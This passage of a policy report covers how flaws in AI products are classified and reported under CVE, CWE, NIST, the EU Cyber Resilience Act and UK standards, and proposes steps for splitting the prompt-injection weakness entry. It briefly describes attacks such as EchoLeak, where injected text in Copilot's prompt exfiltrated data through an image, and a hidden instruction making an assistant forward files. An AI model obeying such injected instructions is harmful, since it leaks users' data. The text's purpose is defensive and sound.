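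The pilot runs for six months, after which the CVE Program will decide whether to continue, change or end it. A participating company can't assign an identifier for a product whose supplier is a CNA. It must contact any other supplier, who can choose a different CNA. If nobody else has published a record after 72 hours, the participating company can publish its own. OpenAI already assigns identifiers for its own software, so if another AI company's model found a flaw in an OpenAI product, OpenAI would decide whether the flaw got an identifier. The rule prevents competitors from issuing records about each other, but it leaves the decision with the company that the record would embarrass.

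Participants in the pilot must provide reproducible evidence for each finding, have a person check it, and map it fully to a CWE entry. They must also identify the product by its repository or download, which is easy for PyTorch but hard for an assistant that runs only on its supplier's servers. The pilot is for flaws found by AI, and it will classify flaws in AI only when they are in software that people can download.

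The CWE requirement may be the hardest to meet. At the CVE Program's July forum on discovering flaws with AI, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that language models are better at spotting vulnerable code than at naming the exact weakness. They often choose the right family of weaknesses but the wrong weakness within it. Okeke suggests using them to narrow the options for a person. The models may be slightly better than the results suggest, because he marked them against answers from NVD, some of which are wrong.

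If a flaw in an AI product is put in the wrong category, even one from the right family, an engineer can end up looking for it in the wrong place. A model that labels every hijacked assistant CWE-1427 would miss the faulty approval check in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. If hundreds of such records enter the list, later models will learn from them, and the wrong label will start to look like the accepted one.

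Severity ratings have a similar problem, though there is a better remedy. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models tend to inflate a flaw's severity when asked only for a score, but that they do better when they answer each CVSS question separately against written criteria. The same method could help with the new jailbreak scales, where a rating depends heavily on one answer.

Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE records to show how one vulnerability leads to another. This would have helped describe EchoLeak, in which the attacker needed both a way into Copilot's prompt and a way to send data out through an image. But the forum mostly discussed AI as a source of vulnerability reports. A few participants described risks in AI products, such as prompt attacks and immature AI libraries, and the survey summary lists "standards/categorization" among the areas where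 the community is unevenly prepared. Participants reached no clear consensus on how much the CVE program should change.

### Plans for better records

By 18 September, the CVE list had gained more than 67,000 records in 2026, nearly matching Jerry Gamblin's April forecast for the whole year. One forecasting site now forecasts 96,000 for the year. These figures come from *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026), an account of the paper CISA published on 22 September.

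CISA's paper divides quality into four areas: how the program is governed, who takes part, how well its systems work and what the records contain. It proposes measures for each, including how quickly the program resolves conflicts of interest, what share of records meets defined criteria and how often published records need correcting. It sets no targets or deadlines. The paper covers every kind of software and adds no categories for AI.

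Counting corrections could mislead CISA about how accurately AI flaws are classified. A record that cites the wrong weakness gets corrected only if someone notices, and outsiders often can't check. The Aidex record under CWE-1039, which seems to describe an ordinary access-control flaw, would count as correct until somebody complained. CISA could get a better measure by having a second assessor classify a sample of records each year and publishing how often the two assessors agree.

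NIST, which had already limited NVD's analysts to priority records, is also reconsidering its part of the system. It published a request for information on 12 August and took comments until 13 October, according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026). NIST wants to replace periodic patching and manual repair with continuous, automated vulnerability management. It asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient "for an AI-driven environment", in the words of ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). It also asked which tasks AI could do and which should stay with people, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*.

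NIST's request is mainly about flaws found by AI and the use of AI to process them. But its question about identifiers and scores let respondents raise flaws in AI, such as the missing version numbers of hosted models. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, and the Software Safety Institute submitted one response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. In it, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and they propose four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem. Going well beyond NIST's question about one database makes sense, because NVD can add a product name to a CVE record but can't supply a version number that the vendor never published.

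### Europe and the UK

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025, as an EU law on network security required. It gathers records from vendors, national response teams and the CVE list, and gives each its own number alongside the CVE identifier. It treats AI products like any other software, so it gives assessors no extra help in choosing a category for an AI flaw. If the American system fails, Europe will still have a public copy of much of the same information. ENISA staff have said they want more European CNAs and would welcome AI companies among them.

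The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does more to compel reporting. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. If the supplier of the bank's assistant learned that criminals were using the flaw, it would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report would be due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

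The final deadline suits AI flaws better than American patching rules do, because the countdown to it can begin once there is a mitigating measure, even without a complete fix. The supplier could remove the assistant's permission to forward files and then submit its report, without claiming to have fixed prompt injection.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration therefore creates no duty to report, and neither does jailbreaking a model on one's own computer. The Act mainly covers products that companies place on the market, including remote services those products depend on, so the same hidden instruction could be reportable in an installed assistant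 but not in one that customers use only through a website. The supplier has to describe the flaw and its severity, but the Act doesn't require it to use CWE or CVSS.

Britain started with advice on how to build AI systems. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which ETSI, a European standards body, developed into a baseline standard, EN 304 223. The standard addresses AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Under it, developers and operators should publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Developers should also test a major update as if it were a new model, which would catch some old attacks that start working again after a change. But the standard sets requirements for builders, so an assessor still has to label a finished report using CWE or ATLAS.

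### Who should run the categories

These institutions rely on four ways of running a shared system:

| | Speed | Trust | Funding | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-funded contractor, such as MITRE | Slow for new weaknesses | High among vendors worldwide, but tied to one government | CISA alone for CVE | The sponsor's priorities |
| Industry consortium, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Months | Strong inside the industry, weaker outside | Members | Members rate their own products |
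| Open community, such as OWASP | Months | Anyone can read the drafts and join | Donations and volunteers' time | Many volunteers work for companies that sell defences |
| Law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act | Years | Binding on everyone it covers | Public money and companies' compliance costs | Lobbying and politics |

MITRE's CVE list is the most successful of the four. By March 2026, 502 organisations could assign identifiers under one set of rules, and databases with little else in common cite those identifiers. Its weak point is funding. Cerkovnik said in April that "funding has never been an issue", which is hard to reconcile with MITRE's warning a year earlier that its contract was about to expire. CISA calls the program a public good and is considering ways to diversify its funding. A government can also neglect a system it runs with its own staff. NVD's backlog lasted so long that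 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited how NIST was handling it.

The Frontier Model Forum published its framework for rating jailbreaks five months after the Fable 5 dispute, which shows how fast a consortium can move. Its members had the technical knowledge and an urgent reason to agree. They also stood to benefit from a scale that made another shutdown less likely, and outsiders can't easily tell how much this influenced the framework.

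OWASP also moved quickly, publishing its first list of risks for language models in August 2023, more than a year before prompt injection got a CWE entry. But that speed made the list less stable. Its numbers change, so a company that has used them to label five years of incidents will have a lot of relabelling to do.

Laws are the slowest of these approaches. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and the first duties took effect four years later. But manufacturers have to comply with the Act, whereas Gold Eagle and CISA's playbook are voluntary. The Act also left the detailed categories to others, which avoided the worst risk of legislating early, that the categories would soon be out of date. A list of AI attacks written in 2022 would probably have covered altered images but not agents. Laws can also lapse, as the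 American information-sharing law did in 2025 when Congress missed the deadline to renew it, and companies lost the protection it gave them.

The best arrangement would divide the work. A contractor with several funders should maintain the identifiers and weakness types, because those need to last for decades. Open groups can propose new categories and publish provisional ones, as OWASP does. AI companies should supply cases and test results, but someone else should decide on categories that affect their products' reputation. Laws should require reporting and refer to the shared catalogues by name and version, so that legislators don't have to define terms like prompt injection themselves.

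### Changing a category

Suppose the CWE AI Working Group wanted to split CWE-1427 into two entries, one for products that put a stranger's text in the trusted part of a prompt, as Vikunja did, and one for products that keep the text separate but let it trigger a powerful tool. The steps below would apply to this split and, with small adjustments, to adding an entry for model extraction or merging two old entries.

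1. Collect real cases from several products and suppliers. For a split, the cases should show that engineers repaired the two kinds of flaw differently. Ten news stories about one famous attack aren't enough.
2. Check whether an existing entry already fits. Some of the records that seem to need the second new entry may belong under missing authorisation, which is older and more precise.
3. Write the proposed definitions, then give the same cases to at least two assessors who haven't seen each other's answers. Have them use the old categories first and the new ones afterwards. If they agree less often under the new definitions, rewrite them or drop the change.
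4. Name the people who decide and publish their reasons. For CWE, the working group would give its advice and MITRE's content team would make the decision. Anyone whose employer made one of the products, or sells a defence against the attack, should declare it and leave the final decision to others.
5. Give the new entries new numbers and never reuse an old one. CWE-1427 should stay in the catalogue with a note that points to its replacements, because scanners and contracts will go on citing it for years.
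6. Remap the old records. Software can do this after a merger, since every record in either old category goes to the same place. After a split, someone has to read each record again and ask the CNA about any that are too short to place. CIRCL's list had 29 records under CWE-1427 in mid-November. If two people spent 20 minutes each on every record, the whole job would take about 19 hours, which is a good reason to make the split before there are 2,000 of them.
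7. Keep the old label in each record beside the new one, with the date and the catalogue version. Leave a record under the old entry if nobody can tell where it belongs, and say so in the record.
8. Publish totals under both the old and the new categories for at least a year, and tell the people who maintain links from ATLAS, OWASP and commercial scanners before the change takes effect. Otherwise, a chart could show prompt injection falling by half in a month when all that had changed was the label.
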